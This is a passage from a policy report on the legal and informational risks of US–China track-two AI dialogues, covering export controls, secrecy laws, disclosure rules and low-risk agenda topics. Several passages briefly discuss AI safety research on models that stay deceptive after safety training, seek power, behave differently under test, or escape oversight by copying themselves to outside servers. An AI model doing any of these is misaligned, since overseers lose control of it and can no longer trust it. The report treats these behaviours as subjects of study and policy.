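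In practice, the letters matter more for demonstrations. A participant who let a Chinese colleague try Fable 5 on a laptop in mid-June would have given a foreign person the access that Commerce was trying to prevent. Rozenshtein also thinks the government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. If so, reading such an answer aloud at a dialogue would be no safer legally than letting the other person ask the model for it.

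Participants may also not know what restrictions apply to one another. The June order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not publish these letters. Commerce could send one about a particular training technique, and the company's scientists would have to stop discussing it abroad, even though they could not find the reason in any public rule.

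The government has since worked out a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls "de facto licensing". Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, that the administration has not published the details of the system, so it is unclear which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Until that is clear, a company in the system might reasonably keep its staff from discussing an unreleased model with foreigners.

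### Weapons and classified information

Military subjects come under stricter rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons, technical data about them and "defence services", which include helping or training foreigners to design, test or use a weapon. China is among the countries to which the department normally refuses permission. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns researchers that whether information counts as public depends on which regulations apply. The arms rules can require approval for a defence service even if the American providing it uses only information already in the public domain.

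The Thailand group's work on standards for testing military AI comes close to this subject. General advice that armed forces should investigate accidents is very unlikely to be a defence service, but an American who helped Chinese engineers plan tests of a particular drone would probably be providing one, even if the help came only from textbooks. An expert may move from one to the other in an afternoon without noticing.

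The arms rules apply to academics as well as arms dealers, and academics have gone to prison under them. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, of illegally exporting data from a US Air Force project on drones. Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with the data and had taken some of it on a trip to China. His case involved documents and a military contract, which made it far more substantial than a remark at a dialogue.

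Former American officials who had access to classified information are also bound by the non-disclosure agreement they signed to get it, Standard Form 312. The agreement applies "at all times thereafter" unless the government releases them in writing, and it covers classified information even when it is spoken or appears in unmarked documents. A retired general who left the Pentagon ten years ago cannot describe a classified test of an AI-guided weapon, even if the weapon is obsolete, until the government has declassified the test. If he is unsure whether something is still secret, the agreement requires him to ask before disclosing it.

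A leak does not release the general from his obligation either, because under Executive Order 13526, issued by President Obama in 2009, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. Suppose a newspaper prints the results of the classified test, and a Chinese participant reads them out and asks the general whether they are right. Everyone in the room can discuss the article except the general and anyone else who signed the form. If he says yes, he gives the Chinese side confirmation from someone who knows, which the newspaper could not provide.

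The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully passes on national defence information that they have reason to believe could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Some agencies also review what former staff intend to publish or say, which works better for a prepared speech than for an improvised answer. This may be one reason the former officials in the Thailand series were comfortable with scripted messages and invented countries.

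### The Logan Act

Former officials might also worry about the Logan Act of 1799, which makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government "without authority of the United States" in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or "to defeat the measures of the United States". The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Congress passed the Act after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to calm a crisis with France.

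Read literally, it could cover a lot of track-two work. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2024) records a meeting where Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, led the American group, and the Chinese delegates included the head of an office in the Beijing city government. The two groups recommended that China consider setting up an AI safety institute and that official negotiators consider relaxing controls on advanced chips for civilian use.

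Prosecuting this as a crime would still be difficult. The delegates addressed their advice on chips to both governments and published it. Asking Washington to change a policy is ordinary politics, unlike helping Beijing to defeat it. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the Americans acted without authority. The Act does not define authority, so it is unclear whether a briefing at the Pentagon beforehand would count.

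Prosecutors have hardly ever tried to enforce the Logan Act. They obtained an indictment in 1803 against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article, and another in 1852 against a businessman who had written to the president of Mexico. Neither man was convicted. In 1964 a federal judge in New York suggested that words in the act such as "defeat" and "measures" might be too vague for a criminal law. A modern prosecution would also have to overcome the constitutional protection of free speech.

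The Act is more useful for accusing people than for prosecuting them. In 2019 President Trump said that John Kerry, the former secretary of state, should be prosecuted under it for talking to Iranian officials after leaving office. Prosecutors did not charge Kerry, but the remark shows how an unofficial meeting can become a political liability. Guest and colleagues are therefore realistic to worry that officials may see dialogues as unauthorised diplomacy, even though a prison sentence is very unlikely. A participant can reduce the risk by telling the State Department about the meeting and not claiming to speak for the government.

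### Chinese law

Chinese participants face broader and vaguer laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in February 2024, covers matters of national security and interests that, for a limited time, only a limited group may know. Its subjects include defence, diplomacy, economic development, and science and technology. If it is unclear whether something is secret, the secrecy authorities decide, and they may decide after someone has already mentioned it.

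The revision also introduced a duty to protect "work secrets". This is information that state bodies and other organisations covered by the law produce or obtain in their work, and that is not a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The law leaves the details to separate rules. An early draft of a ministry's position on AI standards could easily qualify, and so could the fact that two ministries disagree about it. American participants regard such information as background, and it is often what they most want to know.

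In China, much as in the United States, the duty not to reveal state secrets continues after someone leaves a sensitive job. For a period after leaving, the person also faces limits on taking new jobs and travelling abroad. A retired Chinese officer who attends a dialogue in Geneva has therefore probably had the trip accepted by the authorities. Their acceptance gives the officer some protection, but the process also gives officials a chance to say what they expect.

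The Counter-Espionage Law affects foreigners too, particularly at meetings in China. Its definition of spying referred to state secrets and intelligence until 2023, when China expanded it to include "other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests", without defining them. Stealing or buying such material, supplying it illegally, or prying into it for a foreign organisation can count as espionage. An American who asks a Beijing laboratory's staff how many chips they have may only want to understand the risk of an accident, but a security officer could treat the question as spying.

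It is unclear how much the exact wording matters. In December 2018, well before the revision, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that tries to prevent wars. It accused him of spying and held him for more than 1,000 days. Canada and its allies regarded the detention as retaliation for the arrest of a Huawei executive in Vancouver, and China freed him within hours of her release. Foreign experts attending a dialogue in Beijing probably have more reason to follow relations between the governments than to study the definition of "data".

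China also controls exports of technology. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, which resembles the American rule on deemed exports. Separate regulations restrict the transfer of technologies in a government catalogue through trade, investment or technical cooperation. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including systems that recommend content to users based on their data. A company must get preliminary approval before it begins "substantive negotiations" with a foreign buyer over a restricted technology. A Chinese engineer who casually explains at a dialogue how to build such a recommendation system could not safely assume that the rules cover only sales contracts.

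China's criminal law punishes people who supply "intelligence" to foreigners. In 2001, the country's highest court defined the term to include matters that are not yet public or that "should not be made public" under the relevant rules. A Chinese participant may therefore risk prosecution by quoting a document that was posted online by mistake.

### Employers' confidentiality agreements

Many participants who reveal too much are more likely to lose their jobs than to go to prison. Technology companies usually make employees sign confidentiality agreements, which cover far more than export controls do. An agreement may protect test results, release dates, the size of a research team or the name of a customer. It therefore restricts remarks about capabilities that export regulations probably don't restrict. It usually continues after the employee leaves, so a company scientist who becomes a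 professor is still bound by some of the old employer's rules.

Companies can waive these rules. For example, a developer that wants Chinese laboratories to adopt one of its safety tests can authorise an engineer to explain the test, but export law and restrictions on classified information still apply. Most confidentiality agreements also exclude information that is already public, unless the employee made it public without permission.

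An unauthorised disclosure can also be a crime if the information is a trade secret, meaning that it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who knowingly passes on a trade secret without permission, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, faces up to 15 years in prison. A Chinese state university could well be such a body. An engineer who accidentally reveals a secret over dinner lacks the necessary intent, but one who deliberately gives her company's training method to a state laboratory may have it, even if her aim is to make the world safer.

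American law protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. That protection does not cover disclosures to a foreign scientist at a dialogue, even if both the employee and the scientist are worried about the model.

Companies that send staff to dialogues have to decide how much to leave to the staff's judgement. An engineer cannot stop mid-conversation to ask which law applies, so it is easier for the company to tell staff to discuss only what it has already published, or not to send them.

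## Restricting discussion to public information

An organiser can restrict everyone at a dialogue, including professors and retired officials, to public information, just as a cautious employer restricts its own staff. To follow this rule, speakers only have to remember what is already public.

There is little evidence that organisers of AI dialogues restrict discussion to public information. None of the organisers of the 12 China–West dialogues that Kimmel mentions appears to have published such a rule. Participants describe confidentiality rules instead. Meserole recalled in the Brookings webinar that the early meetings with CISS were private and fairly informal, and that the group published nothing about them for a few years. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations holds its digital economy talks off the record. Organisers may set stricter terms privately, and companies may instruct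 their own staff, but outsiders cannot tell.

Guest and Williams make the fullest recommendation. For one subject after another, they judged the risk low as long as participants kept to public information about AI systems, though they did not draft a rule. The Brookings–CISS glossary is the best-documented example of work with public information. In Munich in February 2024, the two teams compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published for six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They did this to find out what each government meant, however, and Brookings does not mention a ban on other information.

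### What counts as public

Research papers and laws are clearly public. So are the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and the models they release for anyone to download. For anything else, a simple test would be whether the speaker could show the other participants where to find it.

The rule would limit which facts participants could share but let them voice unpublished opinions, because a meeting at which people only recited papers would be useless. Guest and Williams suggest that participants discuss what recent safety research implies. One of their examples is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues showed that deceptive language models can stay deceptive after researchers apply existing safety techniques. A Chinese scientist could argue that regulators should therefore stop accepting those techniques as proof of safety, even if she had never said so in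 print. But an engineer who said that her company had seen the same behavior in an unreleased model would break the rule.

The rule is harder to apply when a participant knows something private about a public model or method. For example, anyone can download an open model, but a participant may have found an unpublished way to make it explain how to produce a poison. Or suppose a paper compares three training methods, and someone asks an engineer which of them her company uses. The methods are public, but her company's choice may be secret, and even a one-word answer would reveal it.

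All the participants may have read the same leaked document in a newspaper, but only an employee of the company can confirm it. It would be safest for at least those with inside knowledge to treat leaks as private. A forthcoming paper is also private until it is published, even if that is only a week away. The legal exclusions for published work differ from the organiser's rule, so a remark the organiser allows may still need a licence.

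### Doubtful cases and breaches

The closest match to a published procedure is the AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), though it covers an AI security event rather than a track-two dialogue. It deals mainly with what participants may repeat afterwards. The organisers promise to show each session's rule on a slide, have it read out at the start, and include it in the programme. Participants who are unsure about a piece of information should ask the organisers. The organisers may exclude rule-breakers from future events.

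Most of this would suit a dialogue, except for asking the organisers. A participant who asks an organiser whether she may mention a test result reveals that the result exists, and in a series that an American and a Chinese institution run together, one of the organisers works in the rival country. She would do better to ask her employer before she travels, and to leave out anything she is unsure about during the meeting. Each side would then judge its own information, though cautious employers would probably rule out more than they need to.

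Written preparation makes such checks easier, because an employer can review a memo line by line but cannot do the same with an answer given during a meeting. Before the early rounds of the Brookings–CISS dialogue, the two sides exchanged memos about how they understood various topics. Meserole thought the most useful were about the "failure modes" of AI, or the ways it can go wrong. If each side had believed that the other did not know about these failures and would rush unsafe systems into service, it would have had a reason to cut corners too. The memos weakened that reason. Participants have not said whether anyone vetted the memos.

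Participants would also need to know before the meeting that the rule applies at meals and in later emails, and that it covers reassuring facts as well as alarming ones. They should all have the same sentence ready for declining a question, such as "I can only talk about what we've published."

If someone breaks the rule, the chair can avoid making things worse by staying calm. Suppose an engineer mentions that her company's unreleased model has found a serious flaw in a popular operating system. If the chair looks horrified and tells her to stop, that confirms the remark was true and important. A calm chair would use a standard phrase to move the discussion on, allow no follow-up questions, keep the remark out of the notes and talk to her during the break. She would then have to tell her employer, which might want to warn the operating system's maker sooner than planned.

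The chair would also have to interrupt for trivial breaches, such as a remark about the size of a team. If the chair interrupted only for serious breaches, participants could infer from each interruption that the remark was valuable.

Exclusion is a reasonable penalty for disclosing secrets on purpose, but it could do harm if it also applied to accidental disclosures. People who expect to lose their place may hide their mistakes, and an employer cannot respond to a leak it doesn't know about.

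### How information escapes

A participant may disclose a secret deliberately to build trust. A public-information rule cannot prevent this, but it makes it easier for others not to reciprocate. If a Chinese scientist offers a secret as a gesture of goodwill, an American who has nothing against him can cite the rule as the reason for not offering one back. Participants also have other ways to build trust, and Meserole gave much of the credit to dinners and side conversations. Edelman told Hass in the Brookings podcast that the dialogue rested on "mutual interest", not mutual trust.

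The rule should work best against accidental disclosures. Guest and Williams give the example that discussing which areas of research companies or countries are investing in may reveal what their systems can already do. Someone who explains in detail how a developer checks its models for misuse may also reveal how the developer designed them or what data it used. A speaker who asks herself whether each detail is public before sharing it will avoid many of these slips. But someone who has worked on a model for a year may no longer remember which of its features the company has announced.

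Listeners can also draw conclusions from remarks that reveal nothing by themselves. If several Americans insist that regulators should concentrate on biological weapons designed with AI, their Chinese colleagues may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have become better at designing them. Restricting discussion to public information can't prevent this, because the Americans could give the same impression using only newspaper reports. An organiser could reduce the effect by fixing in advance how much time the group spends on each risk, though some people would still speak about one risk with more feeling than the others.

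A new precaution can be just as revealing. Guest and Williams point out that if a developer starts red teaming its models for a particular danger, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, others may take this as evidence that the models could pose that danger. A sudden increase in overall precautions may suggest that the developer has built a much more powerful model. They mention Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, under which the company would respond to more dangerous models with measures that outsiders might not notice, such as sharing certain information with fewer employees.

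The rule deals with this fairly well, because the company's staff can mention the precaution only if the company has announced it, and in that case anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the announcement.

The rule works less well for questions, which can hint at private information. Guest and Williams note that some advice about testing is relevant only to models above a certain level of ability, so a person who gives the advice seems to have such a model, and the same is probably true of a person who asks for it. If an engineer asks how other companies store a model that can write computer viruses, she discloses no facts, but her listeners will wonder why she needs to know. To prevent this, an organiser has to apply the rule to questions as well as answers.

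### What a refusal reveals

Declining to answer can also give information away. Suppose a Chinese researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an American developer has a model that can break into company networks without human help, and he asks one of the developer's employees. If the developer has such a model, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will decline to answer. If it does not, the chance is 30 per cent, because she sometimes declines questions about work on principle. If she declines, he should raise his estimate from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

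To see what he should now believe, imagine 100 developers about which he knows equally little. Twenty of them have the model, and 18 of their employees decline to answer. Eighty do not have it, and 24 of their employees decline. That makes 42 refusals, 18 of them from developers that have the model, and 18 out of 42 is about 43 per cent. In symbols, where *C* means that the developer has the capability and *R* means that the employee refuses,

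P(*C* | *R*) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43.

His estimate has more than doubled even though the employee has told him nothing. If she had been willing to talk, that alone would have lowered his estimate to about 3 per cent, because only two of the 58 employees who answer work for a developer with the model.

A refusal is evidence that a developer has the model only if employees of developers with the model are more likely to refuse than employees of those without it. If employees always decline, all 100 refuse, including the 20 from developers with the model, so his estimate stays at 20 per cent.

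| How often employees decline if the developer has the capability | How often they decline if it does not | Listener's estimate after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 100% | 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

The middle row describes employees who nearly always keep to the rule. They never admit to a capability, but one time in five they say that their company does not have it. A worried listener may welcome this seemingly harmless denial, but if he believes it, he now knows where the company stands. He will also notice if the same employee declines to repeat it next year. The Brookings–CISS dialogue has kept fairly consistent teams over many rounds, so participants have many chances to compare answers. A rule against disclosing capabilities therefore has to cover denials as well.

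Listeners can also ask more than one person. If two employees with the habits in the top row independently declined to answer, the estimate would rise to 69 per cent. Colleagues who have had the same briefing do not decide independently, so the second refusal would probably raise it less.

The figures are invented, and a listener can only guess how often a stranger would refuse if the facts were different. This is a good reason to announce the rule to the whole room. If a company privately tells its staff to decline every question about unreleased models, a listener who does not know about the instruction may still read something into a refusal. He has less reason to if the chair has just explained that everybody will decline such questions. Better still, the chair can ask participants not to raise them, so that nobody has to refuse while others watch her expression for clues.

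### Guidelines and choice of participants

In 2023 Guest and colleagues recommended several other precautions, which an organiser could use alone or with a public-information rule. One is to set a clear guideline against sharing technical insights that could help others build more capable AI, and to focus the agenda on concepts. They admitted that concepts might be hard to separate from technical details in a serious conversation about safety.

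Such a guideline restricts discussion by subject, regardless of whether the information is public. It would let a tester say that her team always runs out of time before a release, which may not be in any report but would not help anyone build a model. It could also stop an expert from explaining a published method to a listener who had not managed to follow it alone, which a public-information rule might permit. But it does little to hide capabilities, because someone can reveal one without giving any technical details, for example by saying "Our new model can do that."

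Guest and colleagues advise organisers to vet participants for whether they will follow the rules, but do not explain how. The best evidence is probably how someone has behaved at earlier meetings. Guest and colleagues also note that people who have attended before are more likely to know the norms, which is an argument for inviting them again.

Their most drastic suggestion is to leave out researchers directly involved in building the most advanced AI, if they would not add much to the particular dialogue. The other participants cannot reveal confidential information they do not have. This also solves the problem of refusals, because when a professor of international relations declines to discuss an unreleased model, others will assume she knows nothing about it.

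Many organisers seem to have done something like this already, though perhaps not for secrecy. A commentator on China-US Focus complained that most participants in AI dialogues were foreign policy and military professionals, that few came from industry, and that this weakened the technical side of AI safety. The 2023 Geneva meetings described by Il Sole 24 Ore were an exception, since company scientists attended.

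A company could send only its policy staff, who usually know less about how its models work, though they may still know which precautions the company has just adopted and why. Scientists from a frontier developer could also help their side prepare without attending meetings, where the other side could question them. Xiao Qian said in the Brookings webinar that CISS draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, some of whom contribute to the project but do not come to every meeting.

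Nobody has measured how well these precautions work. Their logic suggests that they would stop different leaks.

| How information escapes | Public-information rule | Guideline against technical details | Leaving out frontier researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate disclosure | Stops it if the speaker obeys | Protects methods if the speaker obeys, but not capabilities | Stops most of it |
| Accidental detail | Stops it if the speaker remembers what is public | Protects methods, but not capabilities | Stops most of it |
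| Emphasis on one risk | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Makes it less informative |
| A new precaution | Stops it if the company has not announced the precaution | Does little | Works only if informed policy staff stay away too |
| Refusal to answer | Works only if everyone always declines | Does little | Stops most of it |

A dialogue without company staff hardly needs the other measures to protect companies' secrets, though former officials may still have secrets to protect. When company staff attend, the public-information rule covers more than the guideline does, so an organiser who can persuade participants to follow only one of the two should choose the rule.

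### Invented countries and a mistaken ship

Participants can also discuss sensitive subjects through invented cases. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions the Thailand and Brookings–Tsinghua talks and notes that such dialogues have used simulations and tabletop exercises to move from abstract principles to practical ways of managing risk.

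The Thailand series is the clearest example. The former senior official told DefenseScoop that the exercise about Green-Land, Blue-Land and the dead pilot was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". Nobody had to reveal how often a real weapon fails, because the lesson was about whether a rival would believe the owner's explanation, which did not depend on the failure rate.

The group's work on standards for investigating accidents did not depend on real data either. The official doubted that China would let America's National Transportation Safety Board investigate an accident, so each country would probably have to investigate alone. The experts could decide what investigators should look for without knowing the details of any existing weapon.

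According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), the experts discussed a case at sea in which a military AI system that advises commanders might mistake a civilian vessel for something else. They worried about poor training data and about how far to automate decisions. They also noted that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate after such a mistake, so a local accident could turn into a wider confrontation.

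This last finding is the most useful, because governments could agree on whom to call and what to tell them without learning anything about each other's technology. The finding about training data is harder to use. An invented case can show that a system trained on too few examples of fishing boats may misidentify one, but not whether any navy has such a system or how often it makes mistakes. Tsinghua CISS also describes a case on land, in which the experts asked who should answer for an AI weapon's unintended effects: the people who operate it, the people who oversee their decisions, or the system itself. Secret test results would not have helped much with that question, because it is about law and organisation.

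The Brookings–CISS dialogue has used scenarios for longer, and its participants have explained how the scenarios work. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a programme on war games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote many of them. The first were short hypothetical cases that moved participants away from their prepared positions. One early case combined AI with nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for the subject, but found that an invented case made it possible to discuss. When the group later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI system's mistake from escalating a conventional war.

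Schneider took care that nobody could tell which country a scenario described. This makes it harder for players to defend their own government, and it protects information. If a scenario were plainly about the Chinese navy, a retired Chinese officer who objected that "our ships would never do that" would be telling the Americans something about real procedures. He would have less reason to object if the country were fictional.

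Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyber security who played in these games, thought afterwards that AI would give commanders better information faster but would also create uncertainties that could lead to escalation. Almost everyone wanted to keep humans in control. Players who know that others are watching may be more careful than real commanders, so their choices are weak evidence of what either country would do in a war, but better evidence of which dangers both groups recognise.

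Invented scenarios can still contain confidential information. An engineer who has to make up an accident may change only the names in one that happened at her company, so the public-information rule has to apply to the people who write scenarios as well as to those who play them. The risk also depends on the subject. The Thailand group planned to turn next to generative AI and chemical and biological weapons, where a sufficiently realistic scenario could include real instructions for making a weapon.

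The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings–CISS dialogue sometimes took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said that the differences between their proposals also showed what each side considered most dangerous. Guest and Williams worried about this kind of inference from emphasis, but Schneider considered it a benefit of the exercise. An organiser who shared their concern could ask someone from a third country to write the scenarios, though each side would then learn less about what the other fears.

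## Which AI subjects can be discussed with little risk

An organiser can also limit disclosure by choosing subjects that experts can discuss well without revealing secrets. Experts can argue about whether a country should have one AI regulator or several without describing an unreleased model. A discussion of how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons is much more likely to lead them to describe one. A careful agenda gives participants fewer reasons to break a public-information rule, though it does not replace the rule.

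### Seven themes

In 2024, Guest and Williams listed subjects for US–China dialogues on the risks of advanced AI. They grouped the subjects into seven themes and explained where most of them would become riskier, but they did not score or rank the themes.

| Theme | A lower-risk question | Where it becomes sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Governance by developers | What have companies learned from outside audits of their models? | Details of an audit that reveal a model's design or training data |
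| National governance | Should a country have one AI regulator or several? | Which risks are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International governance | Does AI need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency? | Predictions of dangerous abilities from private experiments |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | When should researchers hold back a result? | How a company protects its model weights |
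| Details of safety risks | How might a model come to pursue goals its developers did not intend? | A new problem that someone has seen in an unreleased model |
| Technical safety methods | How can AI systems from different companies interact safely? | How a method works on a particular private system |
| Model safety evaluations | How much access should outside testers have? | Tests for abilities that are useful in weapons or attacks |

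Participants can answer several of these questions from public records. For example, China has mostly relied on one national regulator for AI, while the United States and Britain have relied on several. Experts can compare the results even if they disagree about what regulation is for. Participants may also learn something new. Guest and Williams took their examples of good company practice from a 2023 survey of experts that listed only Western institutions, so Chinese experts may know of useful practices that the survey missed.

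Talks about third countries would be unusual because the United States and China would be discussing how to keep knowledge from others. Guest and Williams expected these talks to reduce proliferation overall, even if the two countries learned a little from each other. They left out American chip controls on China, and were unsure whether Beijing would be interested. China worries about terrorists and criminals using AI, and it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports. But it insists in its Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. Washington's interest is clearer, since Bessent said the aim of the official dialogue was to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

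### Safety methods with few side effects

Many safety methods also make a model more useful, as training with human feedback does. Guest and Williams looked for exceptions and suggested three.

Multi-agent safety research examines what happens when AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple algorithms did damage in financial markets. The systems in such an accident may belong to companies in different countries, so no developer can prevent it alone. Guest and Williams thought that sharing this research would cause little proliferation, because it improves how systems behave together rather than what each can do.

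Researchers who work on "power aversion" try to stop AI systems from seeking power that nobody told them to seek. A system with a long-term goal might try to get money or influence because these help with almost any goal. If its developers train it not to, it may become worse at tasks that require a lot of influence. A rival that copied the method would therefore make its system safer but probably not more capable.

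Anomaly detection is a way of noticing when a system behaves strangely, perhaps because it has received an input very unlike its training data. It can slow the system down or raise false alarms, and it does not make the system better at its work.

A participant could still reveal capabilities while discussing any of these methods. To explain why an alarm went off, an engineer may have to describe what her company's model was doing at the time.

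Filters that block dangerous requests also add little to a model's abilities, but the two countries disagree about what is dangerous. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a filter that detects requests for poison recipes might be retrained to detect political criticism. Guest and Williams therefore advised participants to consider, before sharing a method, what kinds of "misuse" it would prevent.

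The number of exceptions depends on what counts as a side effect. Bucknall and colleagues include advances that make a system more suitable for deployment, even if they don't make it smarter. By that standard, power aversion could have a large side effect. A business is more likely to let an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) use the company's bank account if it trusts the agent not to exceed its instructions. Guest and Williams concede that many insights about technical safety probably contribute to proliferation at least a little.

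### Tests for weapons and tests for evasion

Guest and Williams divided the dangerous abilities that model evaluations test for into two groups. "Offensive" abilities include knowing how to build a biological weapon. "Evasive" abilities would help an AI system with unintended goals escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer does not control. Guest and Williams thought it was safer to tell a rival how to test for evasive abilities than for offensive ones.

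Testers often have to draw an ability out of a model before they can measure it, by changing its instructions or training it further. Someone who learns how to do this for an offensive ability also learns something about how to obtain it. A government might even prefer its rivals not to know how good their own offensive systems are, since that uncertainty would make it harder for them to plan an attack.

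It is harder to see how a country could use an AI system as a weapon if no one, including that country, can control it. A rival that learns its model might escape control will probably not release it, which also benefits other countries.

Guest and Williams allowed for an exception. If a rival seemed likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use AI for attacks, sharing tests for offensive abilities might improve national security. They did not estimate how often this would happen. They also acknowledged that tests for evasion carry some risk of proliferation. The research organisation METR has studied whether models can replicate without human help, and its methods might help anyone who wants to build a more independent agent.

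The distinction between safety tests and tests of offensive abilities was clearer in 2024 than it is now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), written after a meeting of more than 100 experts from 13 countries in May 2026, lists cyberattacks and persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control. To copy itself to someone else's server, a model may have to break in first, and a model that can break in is useful to an intelligence service. A test of whether a model can evade human control may therefore also test an offensive ability. Participants can still compare methods for telling whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, because these methods would be much less useful to an attacker.

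### The risks of joint research

Bucknall and colleagues studied research that rivals might carry out together, which involves more than conversation. They rated four research areas on the risks described earlier and on whether the work would give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. All their ratings fall between minimal and moderate.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
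|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company's safety plan should contain. They got the best ratings because writing them mostly involves recording what experts already know. The main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes promote technical standards that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues cite China's use of telecommunications standards against foreign companies, but consider such misuse the exception.

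Verification means checking whether a claim is true, for example a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. This does not improve the model, and the two sides can agree in advance which facts to check. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre might also notice its security systems, and a partner who helps write the checking software could hide a way to fake compliance in it. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that second risk.

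Infrastructure includes computers and software for safety research. A partner could use shared computers to build something harmful, although the others would be more likely to notice than if it used its own. Software for running tests is often less sensitive. For example, the British testing tool Inspect and the Singaporean tool Moonshot probably reveal nothing important about either country's existing systems.

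Bucknall and colleagues share Guest and Williams's worry about drawing out abilities in evaluations. They give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which made it much better at many tasks. Testers can use that instruction to find a model's limits, but developers can also use it to improve their products. A difficult test also gives developers a target. Tests for weapons-related abilities may require specialist knowledge that a rival lacks, while tests for false or biased answers do not. The reliability of tests is another fairly safe subject, for instance whether the questions were already in a model's training data.

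These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The last column matters less for a dialogue, because people who only talk cannot hide a flaw in shared software. The third column still matters, because a participant can give away a secret about chips or weapons in a sentence. Protocols have the best rating in that column too, so they suit an organiser who wants a technical topic on the agenda. Bucknall and colleagues did not conclude that rivals should avoid the other areas.

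### Where American and Chinese positions overlap

Discussing a safe subject may still be unproductive if the two sides have little in common. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included laws, government standards, company policy papers and reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

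The researchers read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method they covered. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled any differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views or priorities.

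Overlap was strong on the risks of unreliable AI systems and of users not being told enough about the systems they use. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and other interested groups. The many areas of moderate overlap included bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and the labelling of AI-generated content. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information.

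The moderate cases show how participants could misunderstand each other. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons or hazardous chemicals. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed whether AI would make weapons easier to build than the internet already does. A Chinese government think tank that tests models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese expert could agree that developers should test for chemical risks, but one might mean measuring how much a model helps someone make a weapon and the other checking whether it produces illegal text.

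The American documents also describe outside audits as a desirable check on companies, while a paper by the Chinese company Alibaba describes a neutral outside tester as an option for companies that cannot do the testing themselves.

The findings are rather old, since Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. The American evidence is also narrow. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The sample included only three American company documents, against 13 Chinese ones. The researchers also did not calculate how often their independent judgements matched, so readers cannot tell how clear the categories were.

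*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) found more agreement about extreme risks. In the public statements it collected from scientists and policymakers, experts in both countries worried about AI that escapes human control. A Chinese technical standard told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged such risks, so they could not show how common the concern was. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about self-replication and loss of control in Chinese documents, but much more in American ones. An organiser could probably find Chinese experts who want to discuss the subject, but those experts may not speak for most of their colleagues.

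### Common ground and low disclosure risk

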